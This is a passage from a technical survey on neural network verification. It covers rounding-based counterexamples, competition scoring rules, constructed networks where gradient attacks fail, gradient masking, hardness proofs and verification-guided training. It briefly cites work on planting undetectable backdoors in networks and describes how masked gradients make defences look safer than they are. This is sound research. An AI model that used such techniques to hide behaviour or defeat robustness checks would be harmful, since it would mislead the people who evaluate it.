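1. Darken an image until the verifier only just claims that no permitted change alters its class. Reducing the brightness by another ten-millionth of the original would make the verifier withdraw the claim.
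2. Use the verifier to find the permitted input where the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of this input and keep those that reduce the lead when the real network runs. Stop if the class changes, or after 1,000 rounds.

Jia and Rinard constructed such counterexamples for several ways of running the same network on CPUs and GPUs. The third step does not use the gradient, because at this scale rounding makes the output fluctuate even when no ReLU unit switches. They also prove that borderline inputs exist for any continuous classifier that is robust at some input and doesn't give every input the same class. Between a robust input and one of another class, the smallest lead within the permitted distance changes continuously from positive to negative, so it takes arbitrarily small positive values along the way.

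A verifier can avoid such errors by including rounding in its bounds, but the bounds must account for the rounding in the program that runs the network. Jia and Rinard also suggest using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

The same problem affected the competition. Wu (2025) explained in a message to participants, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, that some counterexamples were valid on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore published two sets of results for 2025, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The choice of tolerance affected only the order of fifth and sixth place, which Kaulen and colleagues report went to NNV and nnenum.

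Tolerance on the inputs can make a constraint that holds appear violated. Suppose the small network from the earlier sections must keep its output at or below 1.8 when neither input exceeds 0.9. The constraint holds, because the maximum output is exactly 1.8. If the judges accept an input of 0.9001, the output can reach 1.8002, and a correct proof that the constraint holds appears to be wrong.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the constraint exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output breaks the constraint only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise other tools. The planted violations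 in the original SoundnessBench are less likely to depend on rounding, because training aims for a lead of 0.01, a hundred times this tolerance.

Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points. On a benchmark of 50 instances about adaptive cruise control, alpha-beta-CROWN reported that 34 constraints held and 16 did not. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 violations, so each must have contradicted alpha-beta-CROWN at least once. None of the three received a penalty, probably because the disputed counterexample was valid only with the tolerance.

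## Proofs and constructed networks that show when gradients fail

Gradient attacks missed 79% of the violations that Zhou and colleagues planted in small classifiers. Small constructed networks can isolate the causes of such failures, which a miss rate alone does not show. Each network in the next few paragraphs has one input between 0 and 1 and must keep its output at or below 1.

### Four causes of a missed violation

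A gradient search cannot move if it starts where the output is flat. For example, the network 10·ReLU(x − 0.8) breaks the limit when x is above 0.9, but its gradient is zero when x is below 0.8. Random restarts work well here, because ten starts have an 89% chance of including at least one above 0.8.

A search can also end at a local optimum. The network

f(x) = 2x − 4ReLU(x − 0.4) + 4ReLU(x − 0.6)

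rises to 0.8 at x = 0.4, falls to 0.4 at x = 0.6, and rises again to 1.2 at x = 1. Its slope is 2 or −2 everywhere except at the kinks, so no part of it is flat. But a search with short steps from anywhere below 0.6 ends at 0.4, where every small step lowers the output. Only 40% of starts lead to the violation.

Sometimes the gradient points away from the violation. Twenty ReLU units can form a sawtooth that starts at 0. In each tenth of the domain, the output falls with a slope of −1 over a distance of 0.09, then rises with a slope of 21 over the last 0.01. The output gains 0.12 per tooth and reaches 1.2 at x = 1, although the gradient points left in 90% of the domain. From 0.55, sign steps of 0.1 lead to 0.45, 0.35 and so on down to 0.05. Each step lowers the output by 0.12, although the gradient implies a rise of 0.1. Comparing outputs at inputs 0.1 apart would give a slope of 1.2 everywhere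 and lead the search to the right.

Finally, the violating region may be so small that no starting point lands near it. The narrow tent from the section on slopes and violations is a mild case, since its sloped part covers 2% of the domain. The problem gets much worse when the network has more inputs.

### The tent in many dimensions

To extend the tent to d inputs, we give each input its own tent of height 1 and half-width 0.01:

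tᵢ = 100[ReLU(xᵢ − 0.59) − 2ReLU(xᵢ − 0.60) + ReLU(xᵢ − 0.61)].

The output is 1.2 times the smallest of these values. ReLU units can compute the minimum exactly, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The output is positive only if every input coordinate is within 0.01 of 0.6. The points that satisfy this form a cube with sides of 0.02, which fills 0.02ᵈ of the domain. Everywhere else the output and its gradient are zero.

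| Inputs | Share of the domain with a slope | Random starts for a 95% chance of landing on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 149 |
| 2 | 0.04% | about 7,500 |
| 3 | 0.0008% | about 370,000 |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | about 940 million |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 3 × 10¹⁷ |

At a million starts per second, the search with ten inputs would take over 9,000 years. The gradient still helps, because the sloped cube is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, times larger than the region that breaks the limit of 1. But with a proven Lipschitz constant of 120, 60¹⁰ tests would settle the question for certain, and random restarts need about half that many inputs even with the gradient's help.

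Gradients can also fail where they are nonzero. If we add 0.1x₁ to the output, the gradient is nonzero at every input outside the cube, but following it leads to the side of the domain where x₁ = 1 instead of to the tent.

Choosing the test inputs more cleverly doesn't solve the problem, because a tent can fit into any large enough gap between them. The domain divides into 50ᵈ cubes with sides of 0.02, so a falsifier that tests fewer than 50ᵈ inputs leaves at least one cube untested and can't rule out a tent there. With ten input dimensions, there are about 10¹⁷ cubes.

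This argument covers only programs that run the network and compute its gradients. A verifier also reads the weights, which immediately reveal the tent in this network. The first layer has kinks at 0.59, 0.60 and 0.61 in every input, so the verifier can split the domain at those values.

### Why ordinary networks may be easier to search

The tent's slopes of 120 and −120 must cancel exactly for every input beyond 0.61. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce this, particularly if no training example falls on the tent. Such tents therefore seem unlikely, but this argument does not rule them out.

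Shallow networks also restrict where a tent can be. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) point out that with one hidden layer, the kinks form complete hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of straight lines. A kink therefore can't stop at the edge of a small cube, and a function with several inputs that is nonzero only inside a box needs at least two hidden layers. A single unit can still confine a violation to a corner of the domain. With d inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − d + 0.01) is zero unless all the inputs are almost 1.

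Random networks are much easier to search than the tent. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer and random weights. When the input is a vector of d numbers with length √d, the output is typically about 1 or −1. They proved that one gradient step of length about 1 is very likely to change the output's sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that step is about 1/55 of the input's length. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for other activation functions.

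These proofs do not cover trained weights. They also concern a change of sign, which exists near almost every input of a random network. A global constraint may instead fail in only one small part of the domain, and the violations planted by Zhou and colleagues show that deliberate training can produce a network that fails this way.

### Gradient masking

Sometimes a violation is close to the starting input, but the network's gradients are useless for finding it. Researchers call this gradient masking. It makes a network look safer than it is, because a gradient-based attack fails even though the network breaks the constraint.

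A common cause of gradient failure is saturation, in which rounding turns the gradient of a very confident prediction into exactly 0. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two kinds of network that were trained on voting data and not designed to resist attacks. These networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. The paper traces the problem to floating-point numbers in PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs and overcomes it with a modified loss based on logits.

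Rounding inside a network can also make gradients fail. Suppose a network rounds its input to the nearest tenth and multiplies the result by 1.2, and its output must not exceed 1. The true gradient is zero at almost every input. The remedy is to give the rounding a slope of 1 in the backward pass, as Weng and colleagues did for Goodfellow's staircase. At x = 0.42, the substitute gradient is 1.2, and five sign steps of 0.1 raise x to 0.92. The network rounds this to 0.9 and returns 1.08, which breaks the limit.

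Randomness can hide a violation too. Some networks add random noise to each input, so the gradient from one run may not apply to the next. Suppose the average output has a slope of 1, and the slopes from single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. One run then gives the wrong sign 46% of the time. Averaging the gradients of 400 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and the rate of wrong signs to about 2%. For such a network, whoever writes the constraint has to specify whether it applies to the average output or to every run.

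Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed the general form of the backward-pass substitution and used averaging to attack defences that use randomness. They also attacked defences that run a long loop of calculations on each input. If each of 50 steps halves the derivative, the final gradient is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size. They searched only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, so the gradient calculation could skip the loop.

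Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, all of which were claimed, without proof, to protect image classifiers from attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for four of the seven, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. Some of these seven also used adversarial training, which they left out of the tests. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

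### How to check for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- One large gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them.
- An attack fails even when it may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling finds violations that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack more successful.

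The signs that concern the size of the input change need adapting for a global constraint, because the domain is fixed. A tester can instead make the output limit stricter and check that the search succeeds more often. The sign about random sampling applies directly, but it can mislead when the network has few inputs, as on the ACAS Xu networks, where random fuzzing beat gradient attacks.

Passing all five checks does not rule out masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, since it does not cover every case. Their paper deals mainly with defences that add random noise.

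A more direct check is to replace the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The attack performed about as well with noise as with the gradient, which suggests the gradient contained almost no useful information.

A method called SPSA estimates the gradient from outputs alone. It moves every input up or down at random by a small amount, compares the output with the one for the opposite move, and averages the results. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used it to test two neural networks and several kernel machines, which are a different kind of model. PGD was the stronger attack on every model but one, and the paper concludes that the others have no masking. This conclusion is too strong because the moves were no larger than 0.001. On the sawtooth, moves that small would give the same misleading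 slope of −1 as the gradient at most inputs, while moves of 0.05 in each direction would give the correct trend of 1.2.

Researchers also combine attacks, since one may succeed where another fails. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that PGD's results depend heavily on its settings, and that many networks that had seemed reliable did much worse against AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. But AutoAttack was one of the attacks that missed most of the planted violations, so it does not solve the problem of very small regions.

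New cases of masking still appear. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes a case in which attack programs calculated incorrect gradients for a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. It concludes that no single procedure yet covers all types of system.

### Why no fast search can find every violation

A verifier can avoid masking and find the tent because it reads the weights. Complexity theory shows that reading the weights isn't always enough.

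In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient algorithm can check. Deciding whether a network breaks a constraint is in NP, because a counterexample serves as the proof. Deciding whether the constraint holds is the opposite problem and belongs to co-NP. The hardest problems in each class are called complete, and an efficient algorithm for any one of them would solve all the others efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

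Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding violations of simple limits on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete. In September 2026, Wurm proved the same result for both monotonicity and counterfactual fairness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same when only a protected attribute changes.

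These results also limit falsifiers. If a falsifier always found an existing violation within a known polynomial time, finding none in that time would prove that the constraint holds, and the falsifier would be an efficient verifier. So if P ≠ NP, every deterministic search with a polynomial time limit must miss violations in some networks, whether or not it uses gradients.

### A logic formula as a monotonicity problem

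Like the SAT ReLU test set, Wurm's proof starts from a logic formula made of clauses. It turns the formula into a network that is monotone exactly when no choice of true and false values makes every clause true:

1. Give each variable an input z between 0 and 1. The value of "a" is twice the amount by which its input exceeds 0.5, and the value of "not a" is twice the amount by which it falls short of 0.5. Neither value can be negative.
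2. For each clause, add the values of its parts and cap the sum at 1.
3. Add up the clauses to get M. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of true clauses. At any other input, M is no higher than after rounding each variable to 0 or 1.
4. With m clauses, compute g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If the formula has a solution, g reaches 1 there. Otherwise, g is zero everywhere.
5. Add one more input t between 0 and 1, and return ReLU(g − t).

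If g is zero everywhere, the output is always zero and the network is monotone in t. If g is 1 at some input, raising t from 0 to 1 there lowers the output from 1 to 0, which violates monotonicity. An efficient test for monotonicity would therefore solve any such formula efficiently.

A short example is the formula with two clauses, "a or b" and "not a or not b". At the inputs 0.9 and 0.2, "a" has the value 0.8, "not b" has the value 0.6, and "b" and "not a" are both zero, so M is 1.4 and g is 0.4. At 1 and 0, both clauses are fully true, so M is 2 and g is 1.

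The same network shows how gradients fail on a hard problem. With 100 clauses, g is flat wherever M is below 99, so the gradient is zero at most starting points. A falsifier could try to raise M instead, but as with the SAT ReLU networks, this can only push each variable towards the nearer of 0 and 1, which is no better than random guessing.

For counterfactual fairness, Wurm uses the same g in a two-class network. The protected attribute is t, and the comparison replaces t with 1 − t. If the formula has a solution, the inputs that encode it receive class 1 when t is 1 and class 2 when t is 0. If the formula has no solution, every input receives class 2.

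### The cost of an exact Lipschitz constant

Finding a network's steepest slope, called its Lipschitz constant, is also hard. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended this result from straight-line distance to all the common ways of measuring distance. With two or more hidden layers, even estimating the steepest slope within a constant factor is NP-hard.

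Jordan and Dimakis proved a stronger limit for two measures of distance, including the largest change in any single input. No efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the maximum slope within a factor of N⁰·⁹⁹ for every network, where N is the size of the network's description. The proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, which assumes that logic formulas like those above take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Some of the loose slope bounds described earlier may therefore be unavoidable for a fast method, at least on certain networks.

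A small number of inputs helps if the network is shallow. If it has one hidden layer of n units and d inputs, it has at most roughly nᵈ linear regions, and an algorithm can list them all. For 100 units, that limit is about 10¹⁰ regions with five inputs and 10²⁰ with ten. Froese and colleagues prove that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do fundamentally better on every network.

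A deep network's Lipschitz constant, the largest size its slope reaches, can be hard to estimate even when the network has only one input variable. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) constructs such a network from a logical formula with n variables and two literals per clause. The network divides its domain into 2ⁿ pieces, one for each assignment of true and false to the variables. On each piece, the size of the slope is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. With 40 variables, there are about a trillion pieces, and the gradient at a random input gives only the number of clauses satisfied by one assignment. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within about 5% of the true Lipschitz constant.

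The problem is easier for some restricted networks. In an input-convex network, the output at the midpoint of two inputs is never higher than the average of their outputs. Froese and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for such networks when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the input's coordinates. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds that the problem stays hard for straight-line distance.

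### Hardness that survives random noise

Networks in hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights, so small random changes to those weights might make the networks easy to verify. Smoothed analysis tests this by adding random noise to every weight of a worst-case network and analyzing an algorithm's average running time over the noise.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not always make exact verification easy. An opponent chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is then added. No verifier can be correct on every network and also run in polynomial time on average for every network the opponent might choose, even with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per unit. The proof assumes that efficient randomised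 algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, which is widely believed.

The proof again encodes a logic formula, using four ReLU units per clause. Three of them add 1/3 for each true part of the clause, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true part after the first. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The highest output over the whole domain is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

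The proof needs a large gap between the highest outputs for the two possible answers, so that noise rarely changes the answer. An older theorem by Håstad provides this gap. It shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish a formula with a solution from one in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. With m clauses, the highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. An output limit halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. The noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average, so it rarely changes the answer. The probability that it does is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the formulas in the proof.

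Without this gap, the noise would matter. Soltanalian checked this numerically by comparing networks whose gap grew with their size to networks in which a single false clause decided the answer. As the networks grew to 128 times their original size, the noise that the proof's method could tolerate stayed almost constant for the first type but fell from about 0.001 to 0.000008 for the second. Small random changes may therefore make some hard problems easy, even though others stay hard.

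The noise in this theorem affects only the weights. Soltanalian says the result does not predict how long it takes to verify a typical trained network, and also acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof.

### Worst cases and ordinary networks

These theorems show that hard networks exist, but not that they are common. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can build a network with hidden behaviour that no efficient search can detect. All of these results concern networks built to be difficult.

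Katz and colleagues noted in 2017 that verification can be reasonably fast in practice, even though it is hard in the worst case. In their experiments, the verifier could ignore many of the ReLU units, which made the search at least ten times smaller. As a more recent example, alpha-beta-CROWN answered every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition.

The number of uncertain units partly explains this difference. If bound propagation proves that all but 20 units are always active or always inactive in a region, at most 2²⁰ (about a million) cases remain. Each is a linear problem that standard methods solve efficiently, however many units the network has. But more units usually switch between active and inactive over a whole domain than in a small region around one data point, so a network that is easy to verify locally may be hard to verify globally.

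## Experiments that combine gradient search with proof or repair

A gradient search can't prove that a constraint holds, and a verifier may take too long, so several programs run the search first and attempt a proof only if it finds no violation. Some training methods also use each violation to correct the network.

### From attack to proof in alpha-beta-CROWN

The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes how the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN usually handles control problems:

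1. PGD searches the whole domain from a large batch of starting inputs.
2. If PGD finds no violation, the program propagates bounds through the network once, for the whole domain.
3. If these bounds are too loose, the program splits the domain into two boxes and bounds each one. It discards the boxes it has proved safe and splits the others again. It also attacks the smaller boxes, where a violation may be easier to find.

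| Step | Can return "violated" | Can return "proved" | Can return "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the whole domain | Yes | No | No, step 2 follows |
| One pass of bounds | No | Yes | No, step 3 follows |
| Branch and bound with further attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if time runs out |

Suppose the small network from the earlier sections, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), must keep its output at or below 2.3 on the unit box. PGD finds no violation, because the true maximum is 2. One pass of bound propagation gives f ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, but this upper bound reaches 2.5 on the box, so it doesn't prove that the output stays at or below 2.3.

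The program next chooses which input to split. It can split the longest side of the box, but Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of that input's coefficient in the bound, and split the input with the largest result. Here that is x₁. For x₁ up to 0.5, the new bound is 1.67, so this half is safe. For the other half it is 2.33, which is still too high. The same rule selects x₁ again, and splitting at 0.75 gives bounds of 1.9 and 2.2, which completes the proof after five bound calculations.

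A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, but images have too many inputs for this kind of splitting. Verifiers for image classifiers usually split hidden units instead. In the small network, one such split is enough. The output is 2x₁ if the second unit is active and x₁ + x₂ if it is inactive, and neither can exceed 2.

### Using a false alarm to choose the next split

A loose bound can also help locate the source of its error. In the small network, the first bound reaches its maximum of 2.5 at (1, 1), which makes this input a candidate counterexample, but the candidate is spurious because the actual output there is 2. The excess of 0.5 comes entirely from the second hidden unit, so splitting this unit removes the error. The unit's true value at (1, 1) is 0, but the straight line that bounds it from above gives 0.5.

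Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, built this idea into alpha-beta-CROWN. Their method, DRG-BaB, runs the real network on the input where the bound is worst. If that input doesn't break the constraint, the method measures the gap between each uncertain unit's true value and its upper line at that input. It then multiplies each gap by the size of the unit's coefficient in the bound and splits the unit with the largest product.

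The example compares two units with equal coefficients. The sum inside unit A can range from −2 to 18, and the sum inside unit B from −4 to 4. If the sums at the spurious counterexample are 8 for A and 0 for B, the gap is 1 for A and 2 for B, so splitting B removes more of the error. A rule based on width would split A instead.

The score ignores gaps between a unit and its lower line, because alpha-beta-CROWN can already tighten that line by adjusting its slope. On the problems that both versions solved, including these gaps raised the average number of branches from 9 to 976 on one network and from 578 to 43,855 on another.

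The main experiment compared DRG-BaB with two other rules for choosing which unit to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would help, while FSB tries out possible splits before choosing one. The table gives the mean number of branches and mean time per problem.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
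| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

DRG-BaB was faster on average than BaBSR on two of the four networks, and faster than FSB on only one. On the wide network, it took no longer than BaBSR on 93% of problems, but a few very hard ones raised its mean time. The paper's claim of smaller searches and shorter times is therefore too broad.

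Li, Song and Li also tried guiding the splitting with ordinary gradients, replacing the coefficients from the bounds with gradients of the real network at the spurious counterexample. The mean number of branches rose from 8 to 310,939 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 695,209 on the wide one. One reason is that the gradient through an inactive unit is zero, so that unit gets a score of zero even if its bound is very loose. At (1, 1) in the small network, PyTorch would assign a gradient of zero to the only unit that needs splitting.

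A failed PGD attack is less informative than a spurious counterexample. Li, Song and Li reject attacks as a guide because a failed attack ends at an input that satisfies the constraint, which doesn't show where the bounds fail. This objection is only partly convincing, since one can measure the gaps at any input. If PGD ends at (1, 0.3) in the small network, the second unit still has a gap of 0.15, so the score would select the right unit. Li, Song and Li tested the centre of the domain, which did almost as well as the spurious counterexample on the deep network, but they did not test the end point of an attack.

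### Visiting the likeliest parts first

If a constraint is violated, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so the order in which it visits the parts matters. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) ranks the parts by how likely they are to contain a violation. Its program, Oliva, favours parts whose bounds allow a large violation and parts it has already split many times, since repeated splitting reduces the error in the bounds. If two parts have been split equally often and their lower bounds on the margin are −2 and −1.8, Oliva visits the part with −2 first.

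One version of Oliva always takes the most promising part next. The other sometimes takes less promising parts in case the ranking is misleading, but does so less often as the search continues. In tests on 690 problems, Oliva's largest speedups over existing verifiers were 25-fold for MNIST classifiers and 80-fold for CIFAR-10 classifiers. Oliva did especially well on violated constraints. When a constraint holds, the verifier must deal with every part, so the order makes little difference.

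A verifier can save time on proofs by skipping intermediate steps. As it splits more units, the lower bound on the margin usually rises until it is positive. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict when this will happen. For example, if four splits raise the bound from −2 to −1.2, ten splits should raise it to about zero, so the verifier can skip ahead to the tenth split and check the bound there. On 500 problems, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with two existing tools, and by at most 44.7%. The bound sometimes falls, however, and on one MNIST network it did so at least once along 28% of the paths. A wrong prediction wastes time but does not make the proof unsound, because every path must still end in a part that the verifier has proved safe.

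Verifiers can also reuse work across many similar queries. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents a program that looks for pixels that can change without affecting a classifier's answer. The program reuses the splits from earlier queries and restricts each attack to a smaller set of inputs. It found counterexamples for networks with hundreds of thousands of hidden units. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, the program marks that pixel as unknown instead of important.

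All of these speed-ups come from small regions around images, so the gains may be different for global constraints.

### Certificates for controllers

Control problems require proofs over larger regions. A controller that keeps a robot balanced, for example, has to work from every state in which the robot may start. One way to prove this is to find a Lyapunov function V, which acts like a store of energy that drains away as the system approaches its target state x*. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the Lyapunov condition is

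V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1.

Requiring this at every state in a box is often too strict, because the controller may fail near the edges. Li and colleagues therefore check only the states in the box where V is below a limit ρ. At each of these states, V must fall by the required amount and the next state must also be in the box. If this holds, a system that starts in the region where V is below ρ never leaves it and always approaches the target.

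For example, suppose g(x) = x², V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, with states from −2 to 2. The condition x² ≤ 0.9|x| fails at x = 1.5 but holds whenever |x| ≤ 0.9. With ρ = 0.9, the certificate proves that the system approaches zero from every state with |x| < 0.9. The system also approaches zero from states with 0.9 ≤ |x| < 1, which the certificate does not cover.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), the work behind the LSNC verification benchmark, uses alpha-beta-CROWN for such proofs. It repeatedly halves the range of possible values to find the largest limit ρ that the verifier can prove. In the example, the verifier could prove ρ = 0.5 but not ρ = 1, so the search would try 0.75 next.

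States near the target are difficult because the margin there approaches zero. At x = 0.01 in the example, V has to fall to 0.009 or less and falls to 0.0001, which leaves a margin of 0.0089. With a margin this small, even a slightly loose bound can fail to show that V falls far enough, so the program is more likely to split the box at the target.

When time is continuous, the input gradient of V becomes part of the constraint. If f(x) is the rate at which the state changes, the condition is

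∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −κV(x).

The verifier can check this with bounds on the derivatives. In practice, it leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, so the proof shows only that the system enters this neighbourhood, not that it settles exactly at the target.

### Search, retraining and verification in a loop

If a certificate fails, developers can add the counterexample to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) put a gradient search before this loop in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, the work behind the cersyve benchmark. Their networks identify a feasible region, a set of states from which the system can remain safe forever.

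A state can be safe now without being feasible. Suppose a cart must stop before position 1 and can slow down by at most 1 unit of speed per second. At position 0.9 and speed 1, it is still safe, but it needs a distance of 0.5 to stop, so it will pass the limit. A valid region must therefore contain only safe states, and from each of them the controller must be able to keep the system inside the region.

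Yang and colleagues train each network in three stages:

1. Train the network on randomly sampled states until it approximates the feasible region.
2. Search for many counterexamples at once with gradients and retrain on them, until the search finds almost none.
3. Run a verifier. If it finds a counterexample, retrain on it and repeat until the verifier proves that none exists.

The second stage saves time because each run of the verifier finds only one counterexample, and a newly trained network usually has many. The gradient search has to follow the boundary of the region, where an ordinary step can easily land outside the region. Yang and colleagues turn the search direction to run more nearly along the boundary, which allows longer steps.

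Retraining tends to shrink the region, because a smaller region has fewer states that can break the conditions. In some of the experiments the region disappeared. An empty region meets both conditions but is useless, so a proof means little unless we also know the region's size. To counter the shrinkage, training rewards the network for including safe states from which the system enters the region in one step.

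They obtained verified networks for all nine control tasks in their benchmark. On one task with two state variables, the first stage produced a region larger than the true feasible one, but the later stages corrected it. Verification time still grows quickly. One fairly small network for a system with four state variables took more than two hours to verify. Yang and colleagues reduce this time by training the network so that neighbouring states activate the same hidden units, which leaves the verifier fewer linear pieces to check.

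*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) uses a similar loop to prove a more precise result. Its verifier searches for states and times at which the network violates the underlying equation by more than a chosen error. If it finds none in the whole domain, the network gives both inner and outer bounds on the set of states from which the system can reach a given target.

### Training a network to meet a global constraint

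The same loop can enforce monotonicity. In 2020, *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* added violating pairs to the training data to make a network more monotonic. Retraining gave no guarantee, so a second method used a solver to correct the network's predictions. For instance, if a score should rise with income, the corrected prediction could be the highest score the network gives at the applicant's income or any lower income. This guarantees monotonicity, but the solver has to run for every prediction.

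*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) makes the network easier to verify. A large network computes a list of numbers, and two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each. The large network's numbers are clipped to these limits before they enter a final linear layer. The verifier can then ignore the large network, because the clipped numbers always lie within the limits.

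Suppose the limits for a single number are x and x + 0.3, and the final layer leaves that number unchanged. For two inputs at most 0.1 apart, the outputs can differ by at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, whatever the large network does. This proves global robustness with a tolerance of 0.4. The true largest difference may be smaller, since the large network may never use the full range.

During training, a solver finds pairs that break the constraint, and the program penalises these violations more and more heavily. A final stage adjusts the simple models and the last layer until the solver proves that no violating pair exists. Every network that Francobaldi and colleagues report passed this check, so each is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint on the whole input domain.

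For monotonicity, they trained networks on nine artificial functions, x + α·sin(ωx), most of which decrease in places. The networks had to fit these functions without ever decreasing, so some loss of accuracy was unavoidable. With their method, a proof of strict monotonicity also requires the limits to coincide, apart from rounding, which means the large network no longer affects the output. This is because the solver treats the large network's results for the two inputs as independent, even when the inputs are equal. If the gap between the limits affects the output, the solver can choose a high value for one input and a low value for the other, which counts as a violation.

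For global robustness, they trained networks to recognise the digit zero and compared SMiLE with an unconstrained network and with CROWN-IBP, a training method that proves robustness around individual images. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images, with SMiLE's results averaged over three tolerances. "Proved" is the share of images that the classifier gets right and for which no permitted change can alter its answer.

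| Largest change per pixel | Method | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Unconstrained | 99.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | CROWN-IBP | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | SMiLE | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | Unconstrained | 99.6% | 66.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | SMiLE | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.6% |

The global guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 0.8 percentage points for the smallest changes and 3.7 points for the largest. About nine in ten digits are not zeros, so a classifier that always answers "not zero" would reach about 90% in all three columns. At the largest change, SMiLE's proved accuracy is hardly better than that. SMiLE's advantage is speed. It needs no new proof for each image, so it classified and checked the test images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP took 11.2 seconds.

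The fairness results were better. On three datasets about recidivism, law school admission and crime rates, Francobaldi and colleagues limited how much a change of race alone could alter the output. Their networks were about as accurate as unconstrained ones and more accurate than those from CertiFair, a method that penalises unfairness but does not guarantee fairness for every individual. The limit they proved is above zero, so race may still affect a prediction slightly.

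### Editing the gradient directly

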